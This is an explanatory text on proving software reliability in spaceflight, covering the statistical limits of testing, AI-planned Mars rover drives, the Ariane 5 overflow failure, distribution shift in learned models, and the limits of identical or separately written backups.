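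A program that barely met Butler and Finelli's target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 computers testing it at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years to appear. A test of any practical length with no failures would look the same whether the program met the target or missed it by a factor of a thousand.

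Fixing bugs as they appear does not save enough testing time. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they remove each bug, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs. For the first program, the trend reached the target failure rate after 23 bugs, but the last of those would take about 340,000 years of testing to show up, because the common bugs appear early and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in the testing of a command and control system, where the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

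Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They concluded that it will survive another *t* hours with probability *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of surviving another 10,000 is 1 in 11. Even this holds only if the tests represent real use, because a program that is reliable in one setting may fail often in another.

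### Prior evidence, proof and simple design

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. For example, they may have built similar programs successfully with the same methods. If a method has worked on *n* projects out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the method will not work on the next program. The formula also assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure that similarity.

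Experience with earlier designs has been more useful for rockets than for software. The Delta rocket's designers started from Thor, an earlier rocket that had failed on 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues found that Delta therefore began with few hidden risks. Small changes are riskier in software, because a fix can introduce a mistake worse than the one it corrects.

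Expert judgment can fill some of the gap, but doubt about that judgment adds to the estimated chance of failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a program fails at most once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case, the program fails every time if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of failure could be slightly more than 1%, with most of that coming from the expert's doubt.

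A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which avoids the need for endless tests. However, it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A proof that Ariane 5's inertial units shut down after every exception would have been correct but would not have saved the rocket. Proofs can also contain errors. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

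They also suggested using evidence such as proof and careful development to estimate the probability that a program has no faults at all. A program without faults will not fail however long it runs, so this probability may be more useful for a long mission than a failure rate per hour.

People can understand a small, simple program more completely and test it more thoroughly. Simple design also lets engineers separate the critical functions, so that the rest of the software does not have to be extremely reliable. According to Littlewood and Strigini in 1993, guidance for Britain's nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands,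 and running that many tests is often feasible.

The argument against testing applies only to extreme reliability targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini likewise deny that they set a universal numerical limit, since what engineers can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

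### Rover drives, simulations and benchmarks

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Both drives succeeded. With only two trials and no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%.

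For someone who knows only that both drives succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for repeated successes puts the chance that the next such drive fails at 25%, not 78%. JPL's engineers knew much more, partly because they had checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, so most of the reason for confidence comes from such checks and very little from the two successes. The drives also tested the AI and the checks together. If engineers had corrected a dangerous route before sending it, the drive would still have counted as a success. To measure the AI's own error rate, a team would have to keep every draft and count the corrections.

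Perseverance's older navigation software, AutoNav, has a much longer record. The rover had driven 45 km by October 2026, more than 90% of it using AutoNav, and its mobility systems all still worked, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Counting each 100 metres driven with AutoNav as one trial gives about 400 trials without a disabling accident, and a bound of about 0.7% per 100 metres. The trials are not fully independent, because neighbouring stretches of ground are similar. AutoNav also steers between waypoints that people have usually chosen, so its record is not evidence of how safely a language model chooses waypoints.

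An AI tool's usefulness can be shown long before its safety. The Perseverance rover received an onboard planner in a software update in late 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the planner as saving time and energy by making scheduling decisions on the spot. It has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (2026). A gain that large is noticeable in ordinary work, but even 1,000 days of planning without a serious error would leave an upper bound of 0.3% on the daily chance of one, or about one serious error a year.

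Simulation can supply many more trials, and it suits planning tools better than flight controllers. A controller may handle ten inputs a second, while a planning tool that writes one plan a day handles so few on each mission that each plan can be allowed a higher chance of failure. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for a system with one input a day, running each test in a tenth of a second would cut the expected testing time for their one-in-a-billion target from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They warned that slow systems usually need longer for each test, and that somebody also has to check whether each answer is right.

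To show that a planning tool writes a dangerous plan at most once in 10,000 attempts, a team needs about 30,000 simulated plans without a dangerous one. At a minute each, one computer could produce them in three weeks. A person judging them at the same rate would need 500 hours, so the team would probably write a program to do it. If that program cannot recognise some kind of dangerous plan, running more tests will not reveal the problem. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, arguing that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results had become more important than the number of tests.

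The simulator may also leave out something that happens in space. If one real plan in 200 involves a condition the simulator lacks, such as a partly blocked camera, the 30,000 clean results are no evidence of how the tool handles those plans. In the worst case the tool gets all of them wrong, and its failure rate is 0.5%, 50 times the target.

Benchmark scores have a similar weakness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which makes it useful for comparing tools and finding common errors. But a situation that arises once in 10,000 real tasks has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 1,000. Most benchmarks are not random samples of an operator's work, and some of the answers may have been in a model's training data. A score of 99% also gives all errors equal weight, although a wasted photograph matters much less than a command that drains the battery.

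Teams can test a rare case directly if they know what to look for. If a sensor fault affects one plan in 10,000, engineers can simulate it 300 times. If the tool handles every run safely, its failure rate when the fault occurs is probably below 1%, so this fault should cause fewer than one dangerous plan in a million. This takes far fewer runs than waiting for the fault to occur by chance, but it works only if the simulation is realistic and someone has thought of the fault.

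All these counts apply to one version of a tool. If a supplier replaces the model after 30,000 trials without a failure, the count for the new model starts at zero. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly that after a bug fix in ordinary software, only a long run without failure can show that the fix did no harm. A team can rerun automated simulations in three weeks but cannot repeat several years of operations on Mars.

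## Reusing software under new conditions: the Ariane 5 error

The inertial reference software that failed on Ariane 5 had worked reliably on Ariane 4, and engineers reused it almost unchanged. It did the same calculations on a rocket that flew differently.

### From ignition to break-up

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the failure back from the rocket's destruction to its cause. The times below count from the command to ignite the main engine, at 9:33:59 a.m. in Kourou.

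| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The inertial units enter flight mode. Their alignment software, which they need only before launch, will run for another 50 seconds |
| 0 s | The main engine receives the command to ignite |
| About 7 s | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 s | A number in the backup unit's alignment software grows too large, and the unit stops |
| About 0.05 s later | The active unit stops for the same reason and sends diagnostic data to the main computer |
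| By 39 s | The computer swings the booster nozzles, then the main engine nozzle, as far as they will go |
| 39 s | The rocket is flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air and starts to break up. The boosters tear away, which triggers the self-destruct system |
| 42 s | The last telemetry reaches the ground |
| 47 s | The alignment software would have stopped by itself |

The rocket was therefore about ten seconds away from the point at which this particular error could no longer have occurred.

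### Why the alignment software was still running

Before an inertial unit can guide a rocket, alignment software must determine which way is down and which way is north. It does this on the launch pad, using measurements of gravity and the Earth's rotation. The calculation works only while the rocket is standing still in a known place. During flight, the software treats the rocket's movements as sensor errors, so its results are meaningless.

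The alignment software kept running after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition. Five seconds before ignition, the rocket began steps that would take several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those points, they wanted to resume it without repeating the normal alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. Engineers therefore left the alignment software running for 50 seconds, long enough for the ground equipment to take back full control. Launch teams used the feature once, in 1989.

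Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. Its countdown on 4 June stopped for poor visibility, but that was seven minutes before ignition. The engineers kept the feature so the software would be the same on both rockets. The board presumed they thought it unwise to change a program that worked well.

The computer scientist Gérard Berry gave the same explanation in a talk four months after the accident (Berry, 1996, *Logiciels*). He said engineers believed it was simpler and safer to let the code run on after lift-off than to stop it, and that this was not necessarily a stupid choice. Stopping a function takes extra code, which may contain mistakes.

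### A number too large for its storage

The alignment software calculated a value called BH (horizontal bias) to check its own precision. BH depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed, which was close to zero on the pad and rose during flight. Ariane 5 accelerated harder than Ariane 4 at the start and followed a different early path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

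The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format similar to scientific notation that can hold enormous values. It then converted BH to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Garlington (1997), who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, suggests in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that the unit converted the value to send it to other equipment, since engineers often used 16-bit numbers for that purpose.

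The board's public report does not give the actual values of BH, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that BH grew by 220 a second on Ariane 4 and five times as fast, by 1,100 a second, on Ariane 5:

| Seconds after lift-off | BH on Ariane 4 | BH on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 4,400 | 22,000 |
| 29 | 6,380 | 31,900 |
| 30 | 6,600 | 33,000 (over the limit of 32,767) |
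| 40 | 8,800 | 44,000 |

On Ariane 4, BH would have reached only 8,800 before the alignment software stopped. The limit was 3.7 times higher, which an engineer could fairly have called a large margin, but that margin is not enough if BH grows five times as fast.

A protected conversion first checks whether the number is too large. If it is, the program can store 32,767 instead and continue. The conversion of BH had no such protection, so an excessive value caused an exception and shut the unit down. Almost any substitute value would have been harmless, because BH was not needed after lift-off.

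### Four variables protected, three not

The engineers knew conversions could fail this way. They analysed every operation that might cause an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH. Each check takes processing time, and the project wanted the unit's computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity.

The engineers left the three variables unprotected because they believed that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin, but the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test this belief. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial unit's requirements and specification, so the supplier had no written information that would have shown that the margin for BH was too small. Nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight.

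Berry noted that if the engineers left BH unprotected to reduce the processor's load, they could have reduced it further by removing the useless code.

Colin O'Halloran, a member of the inquiry board, recalls in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) that the supplier originally guarded against such a large value but removed the guard to reduce the load on the processor. The board's report instead describes engineers adding protection to four variables and does not mention them removing any. The report is probably more reliable, since the board wrote it within weeks of examining the code. In both accounts, engineers decided without checking how Ariane 5 would fly that BH did not need protection.

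Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argue that the engineers' analysis was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory, and Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, argues that the decision became wrong only when the requirements changed. The board confirmed that BH could not reach its limit on Ariane 4, but it also found that the engineers had not fully understood which values BH might take after lift-off. Because they did not know exactly why their conclusion held for Ariane 4, it was harder to see that it would not hold for Ariane 5.

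### The dispute over the root cause

According to Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure cost about 1.9 billion francs ($370 million) and delayed the programme by a year. Specialists soon disagreed about what kind of mistake it was. Nuseibeh collected five diagnoses and considered all of them valid: a programming error, a design error, a failure to analyse changed requirements, inadequate testing and poor project management. But they lead to different remedies, not all of which would have saved the rocket.

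Jézéquel and Meyer called the failure a "reuse specification error". They argued that reusable code should carry a contract stating what must be true before the code runs and what will be true afterwards. For BH, the contract would have included a precondition that the value must not exceed a stated maximum. Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language with built-in support for contracts, and his company sold it.

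They expected the contract to help mainly during reviews, when a quality team would have checked whether every use of the code met the precondition and found that Ariane 5's did not. The program could also have checked the precondition automatically during tests. They did not count on a check during flight, because little processor time was available. Such a check would not have helped anyway, since a broken precondition raises an exception, and an exception made the units shut down.

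Garlington found several mistakes in the proposed precondition. The precondition treated BH as an integer before the conversion, but the failure occurred while the software was converting BH to an integer, so the unit would have stopped before reaching the check. The check also had no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same failure.

The maximum in a precondition is easy to get wrong because programs often multiply a value by a scaling factor before storing it. In an example by Garlington, the program stores a bias of 25 as 32,767. The precondition must then limit the bias to 25. If an engineer wrote 32,767 instead, the check would let dangerous values through.

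An engineer could correct all these mistakes, but Garlington's objection about the reviewers is more serious. Someone at the supplier could have read a perfect precondition and still not known whether Ariane 5 would violate it, because the specification did not include the trajectory. Automatic checks would also have missed the problem, because the tests did not include Ariane 5's flight conditions. A different company was responsible for the whole rocket, and it had taken part in the decision to leave the trajectory out of the specification.

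Jézéquel replied that he and Meyer had meant their article to be much less ambitious than Garlington thought. In a forum post in 2000, *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, Meyer explained that they had not meant that using Eiffel would by itself have prevented the error. This narrower claim is easier to accept, since a written limit prompts people to ask whether the new rocket will exceed it, though somebody still has to find out. The software consultant Tom DeMarco, who had read the original article, went further and wrote that almost no other defence would have been likely to catch the problem. But the board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed it.

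Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, blamed systems engineering, the work of turning the needs of a whole rocket into a complete specification for each part. He thought the programmers had done nothing wrong. Programmers can decide the range of a variable that exists only inside their program, but BH depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, so the systems engineers should have told them what range to allow for.

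Le Lann supported this with a thought experiment. If engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16 bits of storage, Ariane 5 would have failed in the same way, and people would have called it a hardware error. In Le Lann's view, the mistake was in the size specified for the result, regardless of whether a chip or a program did the conversion.

Le Lann wanted engineers to list every quantity that a system shares with the outside world, along with everything calculated from it. The customer would then state the range of each quantity for the planned mission. Engineers would also list the conditions under which each function may run. For Ariane 5, this would have required someone to write down the new horizontal velocities and specify that alignment must stop at lift-off.

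This argument is convincing about where the error began, but Le Lann wrongly stated that the main computer used BH to set the nozzles. The board described BH as an internal result of the alignment software. He was also promoting a method that his own research group had developed. His disagreement with the board is smaller than it seems. The board blamed the software, but it also recorded that the supplier had followed its specification and that the partners had left the trajectory out of that specification.

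The proposals differ in how likely they were to save this flight:

| Measure | Would it have saved Ariane 5? |
|---|---|
| A correct precondition for BH in the code | Only if a reviewer or tester had also used the new trajectory |
| Ariane 5's velocities in the specification | Probably, if someone had worked out their effect on BH |
| Stopping the alignment software at lift-off | Yes, but a similar error could still have occurred in software that the flight needed |
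| Protecting all seven variables | Yes, if the software had replaced the excessive value and carried on |
| Reviewing old decisions when the requirements changed | Probably, if the reviewers could find the reasons for them |

To see the problem, someone had to compare BH's limit, which the software's developers knew, with Ariane 5's velocity, which the rocket's designers knew. A contract would have made the limit easier to find, and the developers would have learned the velocity under Le Lann's method. The missing velocity mattered more, because the engineers had already identified the conversion of BH as a risk but assessed that risk without considering Ariane 5's trajectory.

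### Implicit assumptions and the board's remedies

An implicit assumption is a condition that a system depends on, but that nobody has stated where the people able to check it would see it. The belief that BH would stay within its limit was an implicit assumption, even though several partners had agreed to it. The source code did not explain why BH was unprotected, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find the reason among the project's many documents. The board thought nobody had deliberately hidden the reason.

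Three of the board's recommendations deal directly with this problem. In R10, the board asks engineers to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. In R5, it asks them to review all flight software for implicit assumptions about the values that equipment provides, check those assumptions against the limits on the equipment's use, and verify the range of every variable inside the software or passed between its parts. In R12, it asks them to give the documents that justify a design as much attention as the code, and to keep the two consistent.

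These recommendations work best together. For Ariane 5, R10 would have provided the new velocities, and R5 would have required someone to calculate BH from them. Without R10, a team could have carried out R5 using Ariane 4's velocities and found nothing wrong. R12 would have helped a reviewer discover that the "large margin" had never been tested against any trajectory.

The board also thought that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its limits. The inertial unit's specification did not mention the restrictions imposed by how its software was written. If it had stated that the unit could not tolerate a BH above 32,767, the rocket's designers could have checked their trajectory against that limit.

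Software can now do much of the slow work of checking every variable's range. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues report in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that they automatically verified the absence of run-time errors in large aerospace programs. Their method examines a program without running it and calculates a range sure to contain every value a variable could take under all permitted inputs. If the range for BH stayed below 32,767, the conversion could not overflow. However, engineers still have to supply the right input ranges. If they had supplied Ariane 4's velocities, such a tool could have correctly reported that BH was safe for those velocities without preventing the loss of Ariane 5.

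### Keeping a register of assumptions

An assumption can be well documented and still go out of date. Nuseibeh concluded from Ariane 5 that teams should keep reassessing risks throughout a project, because the risks can change with the requirements. Mistry calls this kind of change "assumption drift", meaning that real conditions gradually move away from what people assumed when they designed or planned a system.

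Mistry's paper, which NASA published in June 2026, proposes that NASA keep a register of important assumptions for its Artemis programme of Moon missions. Each entry would state the assumption, the evidence for it, the consequences if it is wrong, and the events that should prompt a review. Each assumption would have an owner responsible for keeping it up to date. Mistry was an intern at NASA's Johnson Space Center, and the register is not agency policy.

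An entry for BH might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | BH stays between −32,768 and 32,767 while the alignment software runs |
| Evidence | Horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight |
| Review if | The rocket, its trajectory or the alignment period changes |
| If wrong | An inertial unit shuts down during flight |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the inertial unit |

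The most useful line specifies when to review the assumption. Ariane 5 was a new rocket with a new trajectory, so the entry would have required a review even if everyone was satisfied with the software. The owner would then have had to ask for the trajectory that the partners had left out of the specification.

Mistry's examples are much broader. One is the assumption that electrical power on the Moon will be available where a mission needs it, with a review required if the landing site changes or the power system produces less than planned. An entry like this is harder to check than a numerical limit, but people can use it to see which changes should worry them.

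A register can include only the assumptions that people have noticed. It could have included the one about BH, because the engineers had already listed the seven variables at risk. A register can also become too long to be useful. Garlington warned that reviewers facing many written conditions may miss the important one. Teams should therefore give priority to assumptions that could cause a serious failure and are likely to change when they reuse the system.

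### AI tools in unfamiliar conditions

Learned software also depends on assumptions about its inputs. Engineers usually assume that a tool will work about as well on new data as it did on the test data. This may not be true when they use it with another spacecraft, in another place or several years later.

In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a set of benchmarks for measuring how well machine-learning software works when conditions change. For one benchmark, they trained a neural network on 76,863 satellite images, all from before 2013, to recognise 62 types of building and land use, such as hospitals and shopping malls. They then tested it on other images from the same period and on images from 2016 or later.

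| Correct answers | Same period as the training images | 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Region with the lowest score | 58.3% | 32.3% (Africa) |

The overall score fell by less than seven percentage points, but the score in Africa fell much further. Only about 2% of the training images were from Africa, compared with about 12% of the later test images. This shortage cannot fully explain the drop, because the network had scored at least 58% in every region on images from the training period. The drop came from the combination of a poorly represented region and a later date.

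The condition that this network needed would have been hard to state in advance. For BH, the condition is simply that the number must be between −32,768 and 32,767. Each satellite image consisted of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel), and each number had a fixed range. A picture of an unfamiliar kind of hospital stays within those ranges just as a familiar one does, so a range check like the one BH lacked would have accepted every image.

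Whether a network works on an image depends on how the numbers combine to form a picture, and engineers have no complete list of the combinations it can handle. They can record the dates, places and cameras in the training data, which provide useful warnings but only a rough guide to whether the network will work on a new image. A new date does no harm by itself if the buildings look the same, but a new style of roof might matter a great deal, even with the same date and camera.

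The limits of learned software are also less sharp. The conversion of BH worked at 32,767 and failed at 32,768, whereas a network may gradually become less accurate or keep working well on inputs unlike its training data. It makes more sense to record the conditions in which engineers have measured a network's performance, and to measure it again when those conditions change, than to forbid every unfamiliar input. Engineers use networks for cases that nobody could list, so forbidding those inputs would remove much of a network's value.

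Such a test can be small if it covers the right cases. With a sample of 100 African images, a score of 58% would normally vary by about five percentage points either way, so a fall to 32% would be obvious. But a sample of 100 images from around the world could easily fail to show the overall fall from 59.7% to 53.0%, and would include too few African images to reveal the larger fall among them. Someone has to decide which groups to test separately, which requires knowing how the new use differs from the old one.

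Learned software also gives no clear sign when it fails in this way. Ariane 5's computers detected that BH was too large, although they then responded badly. An image classifier normally assigns every image to one of its categories, even images it cannot recognise. Engineers can add a program that estimates how unusual an input is, but they must test that program too, because it may miss the same images that the network misclassifies.

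The same problem could arise with a language model that drafts commands. Suppose an operator has used one successfully on a satellite for two years and then moves it to a newer satellite with the same command names but a smaller battery. The model drafts a plan that keeps a radio transmitter on for 40 minutes, as it often did before, and every command is valid. On the old satellite this used 30% of the battery's charge, but on the new one it uses 70%. The operator could have avoided this by listing the physical limits that the old plans relied on and comparing them with those of the new satellite.

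The board's first recommendation, R1, is also relevant to AI tools. It was to switch off the alignment software at lift-off and, more generally, to run no function during flight unless the flight needs it. A general-purpose language model has many abilities that a space mission does not need, and engineers cannot delete them as they could have deleted the alignment code. But they can limit which commands the model may draft and which systems it can reach. For example, a tool that schedules photographs should have no way to send a command to the engines.

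## Why identical backups do not protect against design errors

Ariane 5 carried two inertial units so that it could lose one and keep flying. But the units had the same hardware and software and measured the same flight, so the oversized number that stopped one also stopped the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several backup units fail for the same reason. An identical backup can take over when a part breaks at random, but it gives little protection against a design error because it contains the same error.

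### The shutdown rule

Ariane 5's specification required an inertial unit to shut down after any exception. This rule makes sense for random hardware faults. If a component in one unit breaks and corrupts its calculations, that unit may send false angles that steer the rocket off course, while the other unit is almost certainly still working. The damaged unit should therefore stop at once and let the main computer switch to the other. On Ariane 5, the backup ran continuously alongside the active unit, ready to take over.

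The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the rule to the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. That culture probably also explains why the rocket could send failure details to the ground from only one inertial unit, whichever stopped first. Investigators had to read the other unit's details from its recovered memory.

On flight 501, the backup inertial unit stopped first and the active unit stopped in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. Restarting a unit would not have helped, because an inertial unit tracks its attitude by adding up the turns it has sensed since alignment. The board considered the attitude too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

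The rule applied to useless and vital functions alike, so an exception in the alignment software shut down two healthy units completely.

The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern over the connection that normally carried its measurements, and Ariane 5's main computer read the pattern as measurements. This mistake is possible because computers store both error codes and measurements as strings of bits. Suppose, as an invented example, that a unit reports angles in thousandths of a degree and its error code has the same bits as the number 24,576. A computer expecting an angle would read the code as about 24.6 degrees.

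A label on each message showing whether the data are valid can prevent this if the receiving program checks it. The board considered the loss of flight 501 inevitable once both units had stopped, so a label would not have saved the rocket.

The board addressed the shutdown rule in three of its recommendations. No sensor should stop sending its best available data (R3). Engineers should confine an exception to the task that caused it, where feasible, and provide a backup for that task (R6). They should also reconsider which components are critical, taking software failures into account (R8).

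R6 fits this failure best. If the units had stopped only the alignment task, they could have kept measuring the flight normally. R3 would probably have saved the rocket too, but it is riskier as a general rule, because a unit with a broken gyroscope would also keep sending data. The main computer would then need a way to tell good data from bad, and comparing two units that disagree does not show which one is wrong.

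### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each of two units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000,000.

If a tenth of all failures have a cause that stops both units together, the chance of such a failure is 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The remaining failures are still independent, and the chance that both units fail that way is 0.0009 × 0.0009, or slightly less than one in a million. The total chance of losing both units is about 1 in 9,900. This is about 100 times higher than in the first calculation, and almost all of the risk comes from the shared cause.

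| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that two units both fail | Chance that three units all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third unit makes total failure 1,000 times rarer if the units fail independently, but hardly changes the risk if a tenth of failures share a cause. In that case, reducing the proportion of failures that share a cause from 10% to 1% would lower the risk far more than adding the third unit.

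The bottom row usually applies to a design error in identical software. Both of Ariane 5's units were certain to hit the same error within moments of each other, and a third identical unit would have hit it too.

Challenger's booster joints had a milder form of the same weakness. The secondary O-ring was made of the same rubber as the primary and was just as cold, and when the joint bent, the gap opened at both rings. Multiplying one ring's chance of failure by the other's would have made the joint look much safer than it was.

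### Separately written programs

Identical programs share every mistake, so one possible remedy is N-version programming. Several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting one another, and the finished programs vote on each answer. This method would be extremely effective if the teams' mistakes were independent.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to analyze simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs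 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

The individual programs were good. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On a few inputs, as many as eight failed.

The students had not copied one another. Some inputs were simply harder, and people working separately tended to go wrong on the same ones. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the effect mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let *θ* be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is:

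average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term on the right is the chance that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all inputs, or 1 in 1,000. Both programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of them, or 1 in 10,000. This is about the same rate as for the two units that share a tenth of their failures, even though the two teams worked separately.

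Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues criticised how the students had developed their programs. They argued that stricter development rules and more testing would have removed many of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight and Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had tested whether failures were independent, not whether the method was ever useful.

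The criticism is fair about the number of failures, since professionals' programs would probably have failed less often. It is less convincing about whether the programs fail independently, because testing first removes the mistakes that show up often and leaves those that appear only on unusual inputs, where other programmers may also have made mistakes.

A better defence of N-version programming is that it reduced failures even though the programs did not fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Averaged over all possible groups of three, at least two programs failed on only about 37, so majority voting made failure about 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made it several hundred times rarer. In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton argued that even the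 smaller gain was worthwhile, because developers had no dependable way to make a single program that much better.

A second team writing the backup software separately might have saved Ariane 5 by protecting the conversion of BH or storing the value differently. But both teams would have followed the same specification, and a second program could not have corrected the mistakes in it. The specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, kept the alignment software running after lift-off and required a shutdown after any exception.

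### The Shuttle's five computers

NASA used both kinds of backup on the Shuttle. Feynman wrote that most sensors had several copies, usually four, and that each copy fed all four main computers. If the readings disagreed, the computers used an average or the majority value. Because all four computers ran the same program on the same inputs, any difference between their results pointed to a broken computer.

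Voting among the four computers was good at finding hardware faults but could not detect programming errors. A mistake in the program would have made all four computers agree on the same wrong answer.

The fifth computer was the defence against such a mistake. IBM wrote the software for the main four, and Rockwell, the orbiter's manufacturer, wrote a separate and much smaller program for the fifth. The crew could switch to the fifth computer by pressing a button. It was the same model as the others, so it protected against errors in the main program more than against a flaw in the computer's design. No crew ever had to switch to it in flight.

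A backup that runs different software has to work with the main software, and the connection between them is one more place for a design error. On 10 April 1981, NASA called off the first Shuttle launch because the fifth computer could not synchronise with the other four. John Garman, a NASA software manager, explained in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981) that the cause was a small timing error in the main software that had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time engineers started the system. The Shuttle flew two days later.

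On the ground, that error only caused a delay. The Shuttle's designers accepted the extra complexity of a second program because a mistake in the main one during ascent could have killed the crew within seconds. A spacecraft that can safely wait may not need a second program.

### When stopping is safe

Many spacecraft respond to serious trouble by entering safe mode. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an ESA statement that calls safe mode a "protective state" in which a spacecraft stops all non-essential activities when it meets unexpected conditions. Like Ariane 5's rule, safe mode gives up on the current task, and whether that is wise depends on what happens to the spacecraft next.

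BepiColombo, a joint European and Japanese mission, reached Mercury on 21 November 2026. *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the spacecraft began a planned 37-minute burn of four thrusters at 18:24 UTC, about 635 km above the planet. The burn stopped after delivering 77% of the intended change in speed, and the spacecraft entered safe mode. It was out of contact with Earth at the time, as planned, so nobody could have taken over. Controllers confirmed at midnight UTC that Mercury had captured it.

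ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) attributes the early end of BepiColombo's braking burn to a software glitch. GeekRadar's *BepiColombo’s braking burn fell short. Its new orbit takes 17 hours longer* (2026) places the fault in software for pointing the spacecraft and controlling its thrusters, but engineers at ESA and Airbus, which built the spacecraft, are still investigating. The short burn left the spacecraft in an orbit of 75 hours instead of 58. Controllers adjusted the later burns to make up the difference and did not need to add any. The mission's two orbiters were still due to separate on 9–10 December.

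The spacecraft could safely stop because engineers had considered this risk many years earlier. A spacecraft normally reaches a planet so fast that it flies past unless its engine slows it down. In an early study of the mission, *Low-Thrust Approach and Gravitational Capture at Mercury*, Jehn, Campagnola and colleagues called that braking burn a single-point failure, meaning that one fault could lose the mission. They proposed a slower approach in which the Sun's gravity would help Mercury hold the spacecraft temporarily without a burn.

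They simulated a complete failure of the burn. The spacecraft circled Mercury five times before escaping, which left time to try again:

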